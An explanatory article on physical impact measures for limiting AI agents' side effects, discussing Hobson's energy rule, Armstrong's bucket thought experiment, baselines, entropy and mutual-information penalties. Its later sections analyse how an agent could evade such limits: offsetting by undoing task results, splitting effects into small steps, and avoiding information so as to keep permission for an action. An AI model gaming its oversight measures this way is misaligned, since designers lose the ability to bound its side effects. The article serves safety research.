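# Limiting an AI agent's side effects by energy or physical change

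## What an impact measure is, and why measure it in physical terms

An impact measure is a rule or number for how much an AI agent's action changes the world. Designers would use it to limit side effects, which are changes the agent causes that its task did not call for. An agent is any system that chooses actions to pursue an objective, such as a household robot or a program that operates a computer. Most published impact measures compare states of the world, or the options that remain open in them. A smaller group of proposals, mostly short forum posts and comments, measures energy, entropy or the amount of matter moved. The simplest, which Donald Hobson proposed in a comment on Stuart Armstrong's post *Reversible changes* (2019), is that an agent should not knowingly affect a large amount of energy.

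The problem behind all of them is that an objective specifies what to do and omits most of what not to do. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) describes a robot that is rewarded only for moving a box across a room, and so has no reason to avoid breaking a vase in its path. The designer can add a penalty for breaking the vase, but nobody can list in advance everything else the robot might damage, such as electrical sockets and walls. An agent whose objective covers only one aspect of a large environment is in effect indifferent to the rest, and may cause major disruption for a tiny gain. Amodei and colleagues expected side effects to be bad on average, because the existing state of the world may already reflect what people want.

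### Penalties, limits and baselines

Armstrong and Levinstein (2015), in *Low Impact Artificial Intelligences*, wrote the general form of the remedy as

U = u − μR

Here U is the quantity the agent maximises, u is the utility function for its task (filtering spam, say), R is the penalty for its impact on the world, and μ sets how heavily impact counts against the task. They wanted u to have an upper bound that the agent can come close to without much difficulty, and R to have none, because otherwise an agent could accept an enormous impact in exchange for an enormous success. For example, if u runs from 0 to 1, μ is 0.1, and doing nothing has no impact, then no plan with an impact above 10 can beat doing nothing, however well it performs the task.

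A hard limit instead forbids every plan whose impact exceeds a cap and ignores impact below it. In *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018) argued for a penalty using the example of an agent that has to make an omelette. A ban on irreversible changes rules out breaking eggs, however much anyone wants the omelette. With a penalty, the large reward for the omelette can outweigh the penalty for breaking eggs, while the small gain from a shortcut does not outweigh the penalty for breaking a vase. A limit has the advantage that it holds however large the reward, but it gives the agent no reason to be careful below the cap. Hobson's energy rule is a limit that defines its cap by the word "large".

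The penalty's weight, μ, is hard to set safely. One could start with μ so high that the agent does nothing, then lower it until the agent acts. Armstrong and Levinstein thought this unsafe, since a million small reductions might change nothing and the next might take the agent past the useful range into dangerous behaviour. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) replaces the fixed weight with one adjusted as the system runs, with formal guarantees on how often violations occur. Even a penalty aimed at a known harm can make agents less helpful. In *The Helpful Agent Problem* (2026), agents built on language models could grant one another favours, some of which damaged the work of an absent team. Penalising the damaging favours cut the rate of harm in those cases from 43.9% to 24.1%, but the share of favours that the agents granted also fell, from 77.5% to 70.5%.

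Computing R also requires a baseline to compare the world with. If the baseline were the world as it stood when the agent started, the agent would be penalized for every departure from that state, so it would resist all change, including what other people do and what would have happened anyway. Researchers therefore mostly use one of two other baselines. The inaction baseline is what would have happened had the agent never acted; Armstrong and Levinstein took it to be the world in which the AI was never turned on. The stepwise inaction baseline is what would happen if the agent did nothing from the present moment on.

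*Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2020) illustrates the difference between the inaction and stepwise baselines with an agent that must open the front door to go to the shop. If the door stays open, the wind will knock over a vase inside. Under the inaction baseline, the door would have stayed shut and the vase whole, so a broken vase counts as impact and the agent has a reason to close the door behind it. Under the stepwise baseline, the agent is penalized once, when it opens the door, for the breakage it predicts would follow if it then did nothing. Closing the door afterwards doesn't reduce its penalty, because once the agent is outside, the baseline of doing nothing already includes the broken vase.

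Closing the door is an example of offsetting, which means cancelling a measured impact with a second action. Offsetting is welcome here, but suppose the agent brings home a loaf of bread and collects its reward. The loaf would not be in the kitchen if the agent had never acted, so under the inaction baseline it can now reduce its penalty by throwing the loaf away. Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans (2021), in *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects*, distinguish undoing a means to the task, such as the open door, from undoing the result of the task. Neither baseline separates the two, since the inaction baseline encourages both kinds of offsetting and the stepwise baseline removes the incentive for either. Lindner and colleagues also pointed out that doing nothing can be harmful, for example when an agent is driving a car on a highway.

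### Energy, free energy and entropy

A baseline specifies what to compare the world with, but not which differences count. They cannot all count, because everything an agent does or refrains from doing rearranges particles across all possible futures. Armstrong and Levinstein called this the fundamental challenge of the approach. The physical proposals use one quantity from physics and ignore the rest, so the exact meaning of that quantity matters a good deal.

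The total energy of an isolated system never changes, so an agent cannot add to the world's energy or subtract from it. A large "change" in energy can only mean that the agent moves energy, releases it from a store, or converts it to another form. For example, a kettle converts electrical energy into heat, which warms the water and then leaks into the kitchen. The total energy is the same afterwards, but the heat in the kitchen can't be used to run the kettle again.

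What the kettle has used up is free energy, the part of a system's energy that can do work. Leaving aside work against air pressure, it is

F = E − TS

where E is the system's energy, S its entropy and T the temperature of the surroundings in kelvin. The most work anyone can extract as the system settles into balance with its surroundings is the amount by which F falls. A litre of water one degree warmer than the room holds about 4,200 joules more than it would at room temperature, yet even a perfect engine could get only about 7 joules of work out of it. A battery that stores the same 4,200 joules can deliver nearly all of them.

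Entropy, the S in the formula, measures how many microscopic arrangements a system could be in. If W arrangements of its particles are equally likely and look the same at large scale, then S = k ln W, where k is Boltzmann's constant, 1.38 × 10⁻²³ joules per kelvin. Under the second law of thermodynamics, the entropy of an isolated system does not fall. The essay *The Second Law of Thermodynamics, and Engines of Cognition* derives this from the fact that physics conserves the total volume of possible states. Squeezing one subsystem into fewer states therefore forces another to spread over more, which is why a refrigerator must heat the kitchen to cool its contents.

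Heat Q that flows into surroundings at temperature T raises their entropy by Q/T. A 2,000-watt electric heater in a room at 293 kelvin (20 °C) therefore produces entropy at about 6.8 watts per kelvin. Entropy production measures waste in the sense that multiplying it by the temperature of the surroundings gives the rate at which energy loses its ability to do work, which for this heater is 2,000 watts.

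Physics also uses entropy to define irreversibility. A process is irreversible if it raises the total entropy of the system and its surroundings, which every real process does to some degree. In everyday use, "irreversible" means that nobody can restore what was lost, or that restoring it would take more effort or money than anyone would spend. Burning the only signed copy of a will releases the same heat and produces the same entropy as burning a sheet of scrap paper of the same kind. The heater, left on overnight, produces several hundred times as much entropy but leaves nothing that needs restoring.

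Armstrong wrote that, strictly, nearly all our actions are irreversible, but many are reversible in practice because we can return to a state similar enough that we do not care about the difference. Reversibility in this sense depends on what we care about. *Foundations of a Time-Consistent Counterfactual Actuarial Runtime for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026), a more recent scheme for pricing the risks of AI agents as an insurer would, treats an external change as a side effect only if the agent cannot undo it alone within limits of time and cost agreed by contract. This is workable for refunds and database entries, where somebody can write the limits down.

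### Four quantities that proposals run together

"Physical impact" can mean at least four things: the energy an agent uses, the energy its action redirects elsewhere, the entropy it produces, and the matter it moves. These can differ by orders of magnitude for a single action.

Suppose an agent opens a sluice gate on a reservoir. (This illustration uses elementary mechanics and does not come from any of the proposals.) A 500-watt motor runs for one minute, so the agent uses 30,000 joules. The gate lets out 1,000 tonnes of water, which drops ten metres, releasing about 98 million joules, over three thousand times what the motor used. By the time the water comes to rest at the bottom, friction has turned all of that energy into heat and produced about 340,000 joules per kelvin of entropy. The agent has also caused 1,000 tonnes of matter to move ten metres.

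Suppose the same water instead passes through a turbine that converts 90% of its energy into electricity. The motor uses as much energy as before, the same energy leaves the reservoir and the same mass of water descends, but the fall produces only a tenth as much entropy, at least until someone uses the electricity. A limit on entropy production would strongly favour the turbine, while a limit on matter moved would not favour either option. Whether the water from the open gate crosses an empty field or a campsite makes almost no difference to any of the four measures.

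The proposals draw on different entries in this list, and not always explicitly. Hobson's rule is about energy that the agent affects, which takes in the 98 million joules in the reservoir as well as the 30,000 in the motor. A cap on the agent's own consumption would see only the motor. The forum post *Entropy production partially solves the Strawberry Problem* works with entropy. Matter moved appears in *low impact*, an article on Arbital, a wiki about AI alignment. The article considers, as a first attempt, the sum of the expected movements of all atoms relative to where they would be on average if the agent took some "null action" instead. It gives this in words; as a formula it would be

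R = Σᵢ E[ |xᵢ − x̄ᵢ| ]

where xᵢ is the position of atom i after the agent's action, x̄ᵢ is its mean expected position under the null action, and E here stands for an expected value, not for energy.

Any limit in joules also needs a sense of how far apart ordinary events lie. These are round figures:

| Event | Energy in joules |
|---|---|
| Pressing a key on a keyboard | 0.002 |
| Lifting an apple by one metre | 1 |
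| Draining an AA battery | 10,000 |
| Bringing a litre of tap water to the boil | 335,000 |
| Burning a litre of petrol | 32,000,000 |
| Exploding a tonne of TNT | 4,184,000,000 |

A total in joules leaves out how fast the energy is released. A tonne of TNT holds about as much energy as two trillion keystrokes or 130 litres of petrol, which is two or three tanks in a family car. Drivers burn that much petrol every day without harm to the street. The engine releases the energy over many hours, while the explosive releases it in a fraction of a millisecond.

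### Why physics appeals

Physical measures are attractive because they seem to need no list of what people value. According to the Arbital article, which variables matter is itself a question about values, with a long and fragile answer, and any list of forbidden changes may fail once the agent gains abilities that nobody had in mind when writing it. The hope is that having fewer side effects is a much simpler idea than having no bad ones. A joule is the same in every task and for every owner, and engineers already know how to measure it. By contrast, the first candidate for R in Armstrong and Levinstein compares the world with its baseline across millions or even billions of chosen variables, including the air pressure in Dhaka and the closing numbers of the Shanghai stock exchange.

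Researchers disagree about whether such a neutral measure can work. In a 2021 interview on the podcast AXRP, Victoria Krakovna said she thought it was probably impossible to build an impact measure that is both independent of human values and useful. In *Low-impact agency*, Naiff and Goel (2023) repeat an argument against measuring impact by mass. Suppose an agent calculates that its actions have pushed the Earth very slightly, and that over a billion years this will noticeably shift the orbits of the planets. Compared with that much displaced mass, killing every human being would count as a trivial impact. The argument applies most strongly to measures that count how much matter is moved, and a shorter time horizon would weaken it. But someone would have to choose the horizon, just as someone has to decide how many joules are "large", because physics doesn't determine either number.

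## A bucket of water: where the energy rule comes from

The energy rule came out of an argument about whether an impact measure can work without human preferences. Armstrong started it on 26 August 2019 with a thought experiment. A robot has to cross a shallow pool to reach its destination. A bucket of water stands in front of the pool, with a slightly different balance of salts from the pool water. The fastest route is to run straight through, kicking the bucket into the pool on the way. Armstrong asked whether kicking the bucket in is reversible.

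Armstrong answered that it depends on what people care about in the water. If it is an ordinary bucket of water and they care about the rough quantity, the robot can undo the kick by dipping the bucket back into the pool. If someone has carefully balanced the water for an industrial purpose, the exact balance of salts matters, and restoring it takes a lot of difficult work. If the water is from the last bath that a beloved husband took before he died, the exact molecules matter, and nobody can restore them.

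Physical quantities barely separate the three. (The following figures are not Armstrong's.) If the bucket holds ten litres and the water falls 30 centimetres, the fall releases about 30 joules, whoever bathed in it. As for the salt, the least work that could restore a bucketful to its original strength from a large pool is

W = 2RTV[c₁ ln(c₁/c₀) − (c₁ − c₀)]

where c₁ and c₀ are the concentrations of salt in the bucket and the pool, V is the volume of the bucket, R the gas constant and T the temperature. The factor 2 appears because table salt splits into two ions in water. With 1.1 grams of salt per litre in the bucket and 1 gram in the pool, W is about 4 joules at 20 °C. The molecules add nothing, since mixing water with identical water produces no entropy. By this measure the widow's loss is no greater than anyone else's.

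Armstrong concluded that no measure of irreversibility or low impact can work without including some human preferences. Four years earlier, he and Levinstein had set out to define "a general concept of 'low impact'". Armstrong later edited the post to reject an obvious fix, which is to have the robot avoid every bucket. Almost any action does irreparable damage according to some conceivable utility function, so an agent that avoided all such damage would do nothing. A useful robot has to kick the bucket when people don't care about the contents and the kick is valuable. Kicking may be forbidden, allowed or mandatory, and Armstrong held that only human preferences determine which.

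### Turner, Krakovna and the price of a refill

Alex Turner replied that Armstrong had framed the problem wrongly. Turner had developed attainable utility preservation (AUP), an impact measure that penalises changes in how well the agent could achieve a set of other goals. He agreed that it is hard to infer from the world what would leave people minimally affected, but said that AUP is instead meant to keep the agent from taking catastrophic amounts of power away from people. He expected a reasonably farsighted agent to walk around the bucket, because kicking it would disturb the agent's ability to achieve most other goals, and he saw no real risk in the detour.

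Armstrong answered that randomly chosen goals might or might not include ones that depend on salt or on particular molecules, so the robot could protect a worthless bucket or kick one that is valuable. He conceded that the detour does no harm in this setup, but said that in others the robot will need to kick "the metaphorical equivalent of the bucket".

Krakovna thought the discussion of molecules distracted from Armstrong's point, and she restated it as a dilemma. If AUP's designers use human preferences to choose the other goals, Turner and Armstrong have no disagreement. If they don't, nothing guarantees that those goals are sensitive to what people value, and the robot may face the same penalty for either bucket. Armstrong called this an excellent summary, and Turner called it cogent but maintained that he and Armstrong disagreed more deeply about what needs to be done.

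Michael Cohen, another commenter, suggested that prices might partly stand in for preferences. For most goals, a new bucket of water with the same salts is as good as the old one, so the agent's loss from kicking it is roughly the cost of making another. The agent would then protect an expensive mixture more than a cheap one, even though nobody has told it what people want. Cohen was "very unsure" that AUP works this way. The essay *Hard to reverse decisions destroy option value* similarly defines reversibility as the reciprocal of the direct cost of returning to the earlier state. Cost works well for the industrial bucket but doesn't help with the bathwater, because the cost of going back depends on how exact the copy has to be, and the widow and the robot would disagree about that.

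Krakovna's own remedy was to use two kinds of weight. The first, μ in U = u − μR, sets the weight of the whole penalty relative to the task. If the robot is running to put out a fire on the far side of the pool, the designer sets μ low and the robot kicks the bucket. The second applies to particular states or goals, so that losing one bucket counts for more than losing another. For illustration, suppose that the detour reduces task reward by 0.2 units and that kicking an ordinary bucket has an impact of 1. The robot kicks the bucket whenever μ is below 0.2. If the bathwater has a weight of 50, the robot kicks that bucket only when μ is below 0.004.

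Someone still has to supply the weight of 50. Krakovna thought that an agent could infer such weights from the state of the world it finds, without asking anyone. A lid and a handwritten label on the bucket would be evidence, for instance. In her view, impact measures can depend on values as long as they require less information about human preferences than learning those preferences in general would. Armstrong said he fully agreed. He had argued only that low impact requires some human preferences, not all of them, since people with very different values can agree on what counts as low impact. Krakovna later cited the bucket example on AXRP and credited the case against value-free measures to Rohin Shah.

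### Hobson's two rules

Hobson tried to do without preferences. In the thread under Armstrong's post, he started from the industrial bucket. He wrote that the difference in the water may be small, but the difference in what happens afterwards is larger, because an industrial part works or fails. He then supposed that someone will pour the water into a nuclear reactor, which will explode if the salt content is slightly wrong. In this "nuclear bucket" case, the robot tips the bucket out and refills it from the pool, and no human notices. The bucket contains ordinary water, and the explosion is an assumption of the story, not a description of how real reactors fail.

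Hobson needed a definition of "significant" that covers the explosion and leaves out a splash in a swimming pool. He looked for it in how well a description of the world holds up over time. Stating some fact about a system narrows down the states it could be in. As the system evolves, the set of possible states keeps its volume, but it can stretch and fold until no short description fits it. Hobson's example was an idealised solar system:

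- Its total energy is a perfect descriptive measure, because the set of states with that energy stays as simple as it was at the start.
- The positions and velocities of the few massive bodies, with averages for the large dust clouds, are good for a while.
- The velocities of random dust specks soon say little about anything.
- A hash of every object's position (a code number that scrambles its input) is useless after a second.

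The robot would get one hour to act and another to reverse what it did. Its action counts as reversible if some action in the second hour would return all the good descriptive measures to approximately what they would have been if the robot had done nothing. The robot does not have to carry out the reversal. Many good descriptive measures depend on whether nuclear power stations work and how much radiation is in the atmosphere, so the robot may tip the bucket only if no reactor will blow up. Hobson called all this a rough sketch with missing details, and said he would not be surprised if nothing of the kind worked.

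Armstrong replied that this resembles entropy, but that people disagree about which states count as the same. Someone who needs only some kind of liquid would accept purple-tinted alcohol in the bucket, while the widow would accept no substitute. He asked whether human judgement would decide which effects are significant.

Hobson said no, because he thought people judge two things to be more different when the difference will have important consequences, and the consequences can differ even if the two buckets are physically identical. He then offered two shorter rules. Under the world-model rule, the agent's action and its reversal "should not make a difference worth tracking in its world model", given a sensible value of information. Under the energy rule, the agent "shouldn't knowably affect large amounts of energy". He thought the first "would work ok here" and the second was "good too".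 He also mentioned a graded version of the energy rule, in which effects that involve more energy are more significant. He gave no formula, threshold or proof for any of these rules.

The earlier comment suggests why he picked energy. He gave total energy as an example of a perfect descriptive measure, and added that the energy in each of several almost disconnected systems is a good one. Of the descriptive measures, the energy rule uses only energy. It also avoids the paralysis that Armstrong described, because it does not depend on every conceivable utility function. Moving a pebble, for example, is still allowed even if it would horrify some imaginable agent.

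Hobson sorted these examples:

| Action | Verdict | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Tipping the bucket when no reactor depends on it | Allowed | No significant difference follows |
| Shuffling an already well-shuffled pack of cards | Allowed, even if the order will have a huge effect | The agent cannot predict the effect |
| Moving about normally despite chaos in the weather | Allowed | The chance of causing a hurricane balances the chance of stopping one |
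| Twitching an elbow in exactly the way that causes a hurricane | Forbidden | The agent has worked out the effect |
| Tipping the nuclear bucket | Forbidden | Much the same reason as the hurricane |
| Building a nanobot that would turn the Earth into "grey goo" | Forbidden | A large amount of energy, in a predictable direction |
| Hacking into nuclear weapons to explode them | Forbidden | A large amount of energy, in a predictable direction |

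"Grey goo" is what would remain if microscopic machines copied themselves without limit, using whatever they found as raw material. If the first machine weighed a trillionth of a gram and the number of machines doubled each generation, their total mass would reach the dry mass of all life on Earth, roughly a million billion kilograms, after about 100 doublings. Similarly, hacking a weapon takes little energy, but a 100-kiloton warhead releases about 420 trillion joules. Neither calculation is Hobson's. His verdicts make sense only if the rule counts energy that other machines release later because of what the agent did.

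### "Knowably", "affect" and "large"

Hobson left the energy rule in words. One way to write it down, which makes the gaps easier to see, is

A = ½ Σⱼ |eⱼ(action) − eⱼ(nothing)| ≤ L

Here L is the limit, and j runs over a list of places and forms energy can take, such as the fuel in a reactor or the heat in the air around it. The term eⱼ(action) is the energy the agent expects to find in entry j if it acts, and eⱼ(nothing) is what it expects if it does nothing. The half is there because every joule missing from one entry turns up in another and would otherwise be counted twice.

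Because of the word "knowably", the formula compares expected outcomes instead of actual ones. This excuses the shuffled cards and the ordinary elbow movements, whose effects the agent cannot foresee, and makes the rule stricter for an agent that predicts better. But "knowably" is broader than "knowingly", because it also covers effects that the agent doesn't know about but could discover with a little checking. Suppose that the nuclear bucket has a delivery note on the handle and the robot doesn't read it. If the rule covers only what the agent knows, the robot is allowed to tip the bucket and is rewarded for not looking. Forbidding the tipping requires a rule that also covers what it could know, and then someone has to decide how much checking to require. Hobson's hurricane example, in which the robot "figures out" the right twitch, suggests that he meant actual knowledge. He also did not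 say how confident the agent has to be. The formula averages over possible outcomes, so it would count a one-in-a-thousand chance of setting off that 100-kiloton warhead as 420 billion joules.

The word "affect" makes the rule cover the weapons and the nanobots, but it doesn't specify how far into the future to look or how finely to divide the world. Suppose a robot carries a 20-litre can of petrol from one garage to the garage next door. The robot has affected 640 million joules if each garage is a separate entry in the list, but none if the whole street is one entry. "Affect" also doesn't distinguish causing from preventing. A robot that stops someone else from tipping the nuclear bucket changes the expected energy by as much as a robot that tips it, so the formula gives both the same score. Hobson's longer sketch compares the world with what would have happened had the robot done nothing,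 but his one-sentence rule doesn't specify a baseline.

The rule relies on the word "large" to separate accidents from ordinary work. In the bucket examples, the splash releases about 30 joules and a large power reactor produces around 3 billion joules of heat every second, so almost any limit in between would work. Household tasks make the limit harder to set. Heating 150 litres of bathwater from 10 °C to 40 °C takes about 19 million joules, while a hand grenade releases roughly one million. A limit that lets a robot run a bath would also let it set off more than a dozen grenades. Hobson did not say whether the limit applies to each action, each day or the agent's whole lifetime. If it applies to each action, an agent could stay under it by splitting a large effect into small steps.

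### Where the two rules disagree

In a variant of Hobson's story, a dish of living cells replaces the reactor. The cells are the last of a line that took years to breed, and the laboratory needs the carefully balanced water in the bucket to keep them alive. The robot knows this, kicks the bucket into the pool and refills it. When a technician uses the new water, the cells die. The kick involves a few tens of joules, counting the splash, so the energy rule allows it under any limit that lets the robot walk. The world-model rule forbids it, because the laboratory's work for years to come depends on whether the cells are alive, and any decent model of the laboratory would track that.

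The rules can also conflict in the opposite direction. Suppose a robot pumps 1,000 tonnes of water into a reservoir ten metres up, then lets it run back down through a turbine to where it started. The water gains 98 million joules on the way up, so a limit of 50 million joules forbids the pumping. If the pump and turbine are each 90% efficient, the lasting difference is about 21 million joules of waste heat, little more than it takes to heat the water for one bath. The world-model rule would probably allow this.

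Hobson offered the two rules as alternatives that both handle his examples, and did not claim that they always agree. The energy rule is easier to check, since an engineer can estimate joules without inspecting the agent's model of the world. The world-model rule covers more kinds of harm, but only harms to things that count as "worth tracking".

### Do human values come back through "worth tracking"?

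Hobson made the world-model rule conditional on a sensible value of information. In decision theory, the value of learning a fact X is

V(X) = E[maxₐ E(U | a, X)] − maxₐ E(U | a)

This is the expected utility of choosing the best action a after learning X, minus the expected utility of choosing without learning X. (E stands for an expected value.) The result depends on whose utility function U is. If U measures only how quickly the robot crosses the pool, then learning what will happen to a reactor next week changes none of the robot's choices, so V is zero and the explosion is not worth tracking. If U measures what people want, the rule works, but it contains the preferences that Hobson meant to leave out.

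Hobson's best answer is a third reading, in which U rewards only accurate prediction. A fact is then worth tracking if it helps to forecast many other things. His example was the phase of the moon, which helps to predict both the output of tidal power stations and the migration of moths. A reactor explosion would spoil forecasts about a whole region for years, whereas the eddies in a swimming pool would not spoil any for long. On this reading, Hobson could fairly say that he was referring to future consequences and not to human judgement.

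The best reply on Armstrong's side is that a designer still has to choose which forecasts count and how accurate they need to be. If a model is scored on predicting the position of every molecule, almost everything is worth tracking, but if it is scored on regional averages, it can miss a single death. Hobson's preference for descriptions that stay simple over time narrows the choice but doesn't settle it. In response to the same difficulty, a contributor to the wiki page *low impact* suggested training the agent to recognise which changes people consider important, since learning has a better record than hand-written definitions.

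If the widow finds out that the robot has replaced the bathwater in the bucket with water from the pool, her grief may change what she says and does for months, and a good enough model of her would predict those changes. On the predictive reading, the world-model rule could therefore protect the bucket without anyone telling the robot what the water meant. The energy rule could not, because her grief involves very little energy. If she never finds out, there is nothing further to predict and both rules allow the swap, even though many people would say that the robot has wronged her.

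## A pack of cards: effects the agent does not know

Hobson's energy rule lets a robot reshuffle a well-shuffled pack of cards because the robot doesn't know their order before or after.

To make the reasoning easier to follow, this section attaches a machine to the pack. The machine and the calculations that use it are not Hobson's. The machine turns over the top card and, if the card is red, opens a reservoir's sluice gate, which again releases about 98 million joules. The robot knows how the machine works, and the energy rule limits the robot to one million joules.

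### Reshuffling, shuffling and stacking

Suppose the robot reshuffles a shuffled pack. The chance of a red card on top is one half before and after, so the expected release is 49 million joules either way. The energy rule compares these expected values, so it allows the reshuffle, even though half the time the reshuffle changes whether the gate opens. If the rule instead measured the difference in each possible outcome and then averaged, the reshuffle would score 49 million joules, and the robot could never reshuffle the pack.

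Now suppose the pack is sorted and the robot knows a black card is on top. If the robot does nothing, the gate stays shut. Shuffling raises the chance of a red card from zero to one half, which scores 49 million joules, so the rule forbids it. Stacking a shuffled pack to put a red card on top raises the chance from one half to one, which also scores 49 million joules and is also forbidden.

Handling the cards takes nearly the same work in all three acts. Seven shuffles, each lifting half the pack by five centimetres, take about 0.16 joules. Stacking the pack by lifting 52 cards one at a time by ten centimetres takes about 0.09 joules. Putting an unknown pack into a chosen order must release some heat, because it erases the old order, and erasing one bit of information releases at least kT ln 2. For a whole pack at 300 kelvin, the temperature of a warm room, the minimum is about 6.5 × 10⁻¹⁹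 joules, less than the energy of two photons of green light.

The robot's knowledge and the machine's use of the cards therefore together distinguish the acts. If the top card decides a bet between two players instead of opening a gate, almost no energy depends on it, so the energy rule allows all three acts, including the one that is cheating.

### Counting knowledge in bits

Mutual information puts a number on the robot's knowledge without reference to energy. A pack has 52! possible orders, about 8 × 10⁶⁷, so specifying one of them takes log₂ 52!, or about 226 bits. If A is the agent's choice and X is the final order of the cards, the mutual information between them is

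I(A; X) = H(X) − H(X | A)

Here H(X) is the uncertainty about the order, in bits, and H(X | A) is the uncertainty that remains once someone learns what the agent chose.

| Act | What the agent chooses | Mutual information |
|---|---|---|
| Reshuffling a shuffled pack | Whether to reshuffle | 0 bits |
| Shuffling a sorted pack | Whether to shuffle | At most 1 bit |
| Stacking to put a red card on top | The colour of the top card | At most 1 bit |
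| Stacking the whole pack | One of 52! orders | Up to 226 bits |

The measure shows how precisely the agent controls the result, but it is a poor guide to damage. Shuffling a sorted pack scores at most one bit, even though it destroys 226 bits of order that somebody may have wanted.

Real shuffling also leaves traces of the old order. *How many shuffles to randomize a deck of cards?* (Trefethen and Trefethen, 1998) calculates how much information survives after riffle-shuffling a pack whose order was known. The first shuffle removes almost exactly 52 bits. About 70 bits remain after three shuffles, 7.9 after five and 0.5 after seven. According to Science News' *Disorder in the Deck*, the Trefethens argued that five shuffles mix the pack reasonably well and six make thorough mixing practically certain.

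The better-known answer is seven shuffles, which the mathematician Persi Diaconis and his colleagues obtained with a different measure. Their measure corresponds to how much an ideal gambler could win against a house that assumes the pack is random. After five shuffles only 3.5% of the information is left, but the gambler can still expect to win more than half as much as from a pack in known order. The gambler's measure is safer for limiting an agent, because a few leftover bits of information can be enough to win a bet.

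Whether a pack is "well shuffled" also depends on what the observer knows. A magician may have memorised the order of a pack that looks random to the robot. Reshuffling it would ruin the trick, but both of Hobson's rules allow it because the robot's own forecasts stay the same. The rules allow effects that the robot cannot foresee, even when someone else can.

### Kulveit's penalty on distant influence

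In 2022 Jan Kulveit, an AI alignment researcher, suggested penalising an AI for acquiring resources, for example by using "some mutual information measure between the AI and distant parts of the environment". This was the first of 15 ideas he wrote down in about 40 minutes in reply to Eliezer Yudkowsky's *Let's See You Write That Corrigibility Tag* (2022), a forum post that challenged readers to list design principles for an AI that would carry out one limited task without destroying the world. Kulveit gave no formula and did not say which distant parts he meant, though they would include an asteroid.

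Knowing everything about a household robot's plans and memory should not help anyone guess how the rocks on an asteroid are arranged. If the robot plans to mine the asteroid, its plans show which rocks will be removed and where they will end up, so the mutual information between the robot and the asteroid rises. The penalty would apply to slow, low-energy mining as well as blasting, and nobody has to decide how many joules count as "large".

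The measure would miss any harm that stays local, from a flooded campsite to a poisoned city. It would also give a low score to a choice between a few options, even if the results were enormous. Amodei and colleagues had already described this weakness in a related measure called empowerment, which is the greatest possible mutual information between an agent's future actions and the state that follows. An agent with a button that cuts off power to a million homes has one bit of empowerment, since it can only press or not press. An agent has maximum empowerment if somebody writes down everything it does, even if the notebook is the only thing that changes. Likewise, an AI that only decides whether to blow up the asteroid has at most one bit of influence over it.

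Another problem with Kulveit's version is that mutual information is symmetric, so it penalises observing as well as acting. An AI that photographs the asteroid through a telescope gains millions of bits of information about it without changing it. A designer could avoid penalising the photograph by counting only the information that passes from the agent's actions to the asteroid's later state.

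Another commenter in the thread proposed that an AI should neither affect nor reason about anything outside a small region of space and time. The commenter saw that these two demands conflict, because an AI cannot avoid accidentally affecting distant things without thinking about them. The commenter suggested choosing tasks where the conflict does not arise, and having the AI report an error when it does.

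### Apricots or biscuits

Armstrong and Levinstein described an AI that makes breakfast on election day for an unpredictable voter. Partly because he eats apricots instead of biscuits, he votes for Alice instead of Bob, and Alice wins. They held that the breakfast should not count as high impact, because all sorts of minor effects could swing an election that close. Under one measure they proposed to capture this idea, an AI has low impact if learning that it was switched on reveals no more about the future than learning many other facts would. For example, learning that the voter's bus was late might reveal as much about the winner as learning what he ate for breakfast.

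The voter in the original example is unpredictable, so the AI cannot foresee how breakfast will affect his vote, and serving him apricots is like reshuffling a shuffled pack. Daniel Filan, host of the podcast AXRP, restated the case with a voter called Charlie, who casts the deciding vote. Without the AI, Charlie would eat apricots and vote for Alice. He would prefer biscuits, and would vote for Bob if he got them. An AI that knows this can decide the election through its choice of breakfast, which is closer to stacking the pack.

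Filan took Armstrong and Levinstein to mean that the AI should serve the biscuits, and he was not so sure. Even if each election could have gone either way for trivial reasons, an agent allowed to settle many close contests could put too much selection pressure on important features of the world. For example, an agent that settled 20 two-way contests would choose among about a million combinations of results. Armstrong also suggested a variant to him in which the vote depends on a "mega-breakfast" that only the AI can make. Filan's instinct was that the AI should cook something normal in that case, and he counted this as a reason to serve apricots in the original one.

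On election day, the two results differ by a pencil mark on a ballot paper, which takes less than a joule to make. The biscuits may contain several hundred thousand joules more food energy than the apricots, but that difference has nothing to do with the election. The election matters under the energy rule only if the agent looks further ahead. Suppose Alice has promised to close a one-gigawatt power station that Bob would keep open. The station produces about 3 × 10¹⁶ joules of electricity a year, so under the rule an agent that looks a year ahead and understands Charlie may not serve the biscuits. If the candidates differ only over schools or free speech, the rule does little to stop the agent from changing the result.

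If the AI is equally likely to serve either breakfast and Charlie is completely predictable, the breakfast and the result share one bit of mutual information, far less than the 226 bits for idly stacking a pack of cards. If apricots make him 51% likely to vote for Alice and biscuits make him 49% likely, the mutual information falls to about 0.0003 bits. The energy rule would count the same two-point shift as about 630 trillion joules a year, more than a 100-kiloton warhead releases.

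### The incentive to stay ignorant

An agent that predicts badly gets a lower score under all of these measures. Armstrong and Levinstein saw this as an advantage, because an AI that has difficulty predicting an event tends to give it more similar probabilities with and without its own activity, which helps to separate inadvertent effects from deliberate ones. But an agent can often choose how much to find out, so it could lower its score by learning less.

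We can extend the example of the machine that opens the sluice gate by giving the robot a reward of 1 for reshuffling the shuffled pack. The robot may look at the top card first without penalty. If it doesn't look, the rule lets it shuffle and collect the reward. If it looks, it loses the reward whichever card it sees. After a black card, shuffling would raise the chance of a release from zero to one half, so the rule forbids it. After a red card, shuffling would lower the chance from one to one half, and the rule forbids that too, although it might prevent a flood.

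Free information never lowers an ordinary decision-maker's expected utility, because they can always ignore it. Here the value of looking is −1, because the limit depends on what the robot knows, and ignoring what it learned does not make a forbidden action permitted again.

This incentive arises only when the possible changes in energy partly cancel, as they do with red and black cards. Let d be the change in energy the agent would expect if it knew some further fact. Without the fact, its score is |E[d]|. If it learns the fact, its average score is E[|d|], which is never smaller. The two are equal when all the possible changes go in the same direction. Otherwise, ignorance lowers the average score.

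A hard limit can give an agent a reason to stay ignorant even when no effects cancel out. In the example of the nuclear bucket with the unread delivery note, suppose an explosion would release 10 billion joules and the limit is 50 million. If the robot thinks there is a 1% chance that the water is for a reactor, it expects to affect 100 million joules by tipping the bucket. That is over the limit, so it has good reason to read the note, which will probably show that tipping the bucket is allowed. If it puts the chance at 0.1%, it expects to affect 10 million joules and is allowed to tip the bucket at once, so reading the note could only take that permission away.

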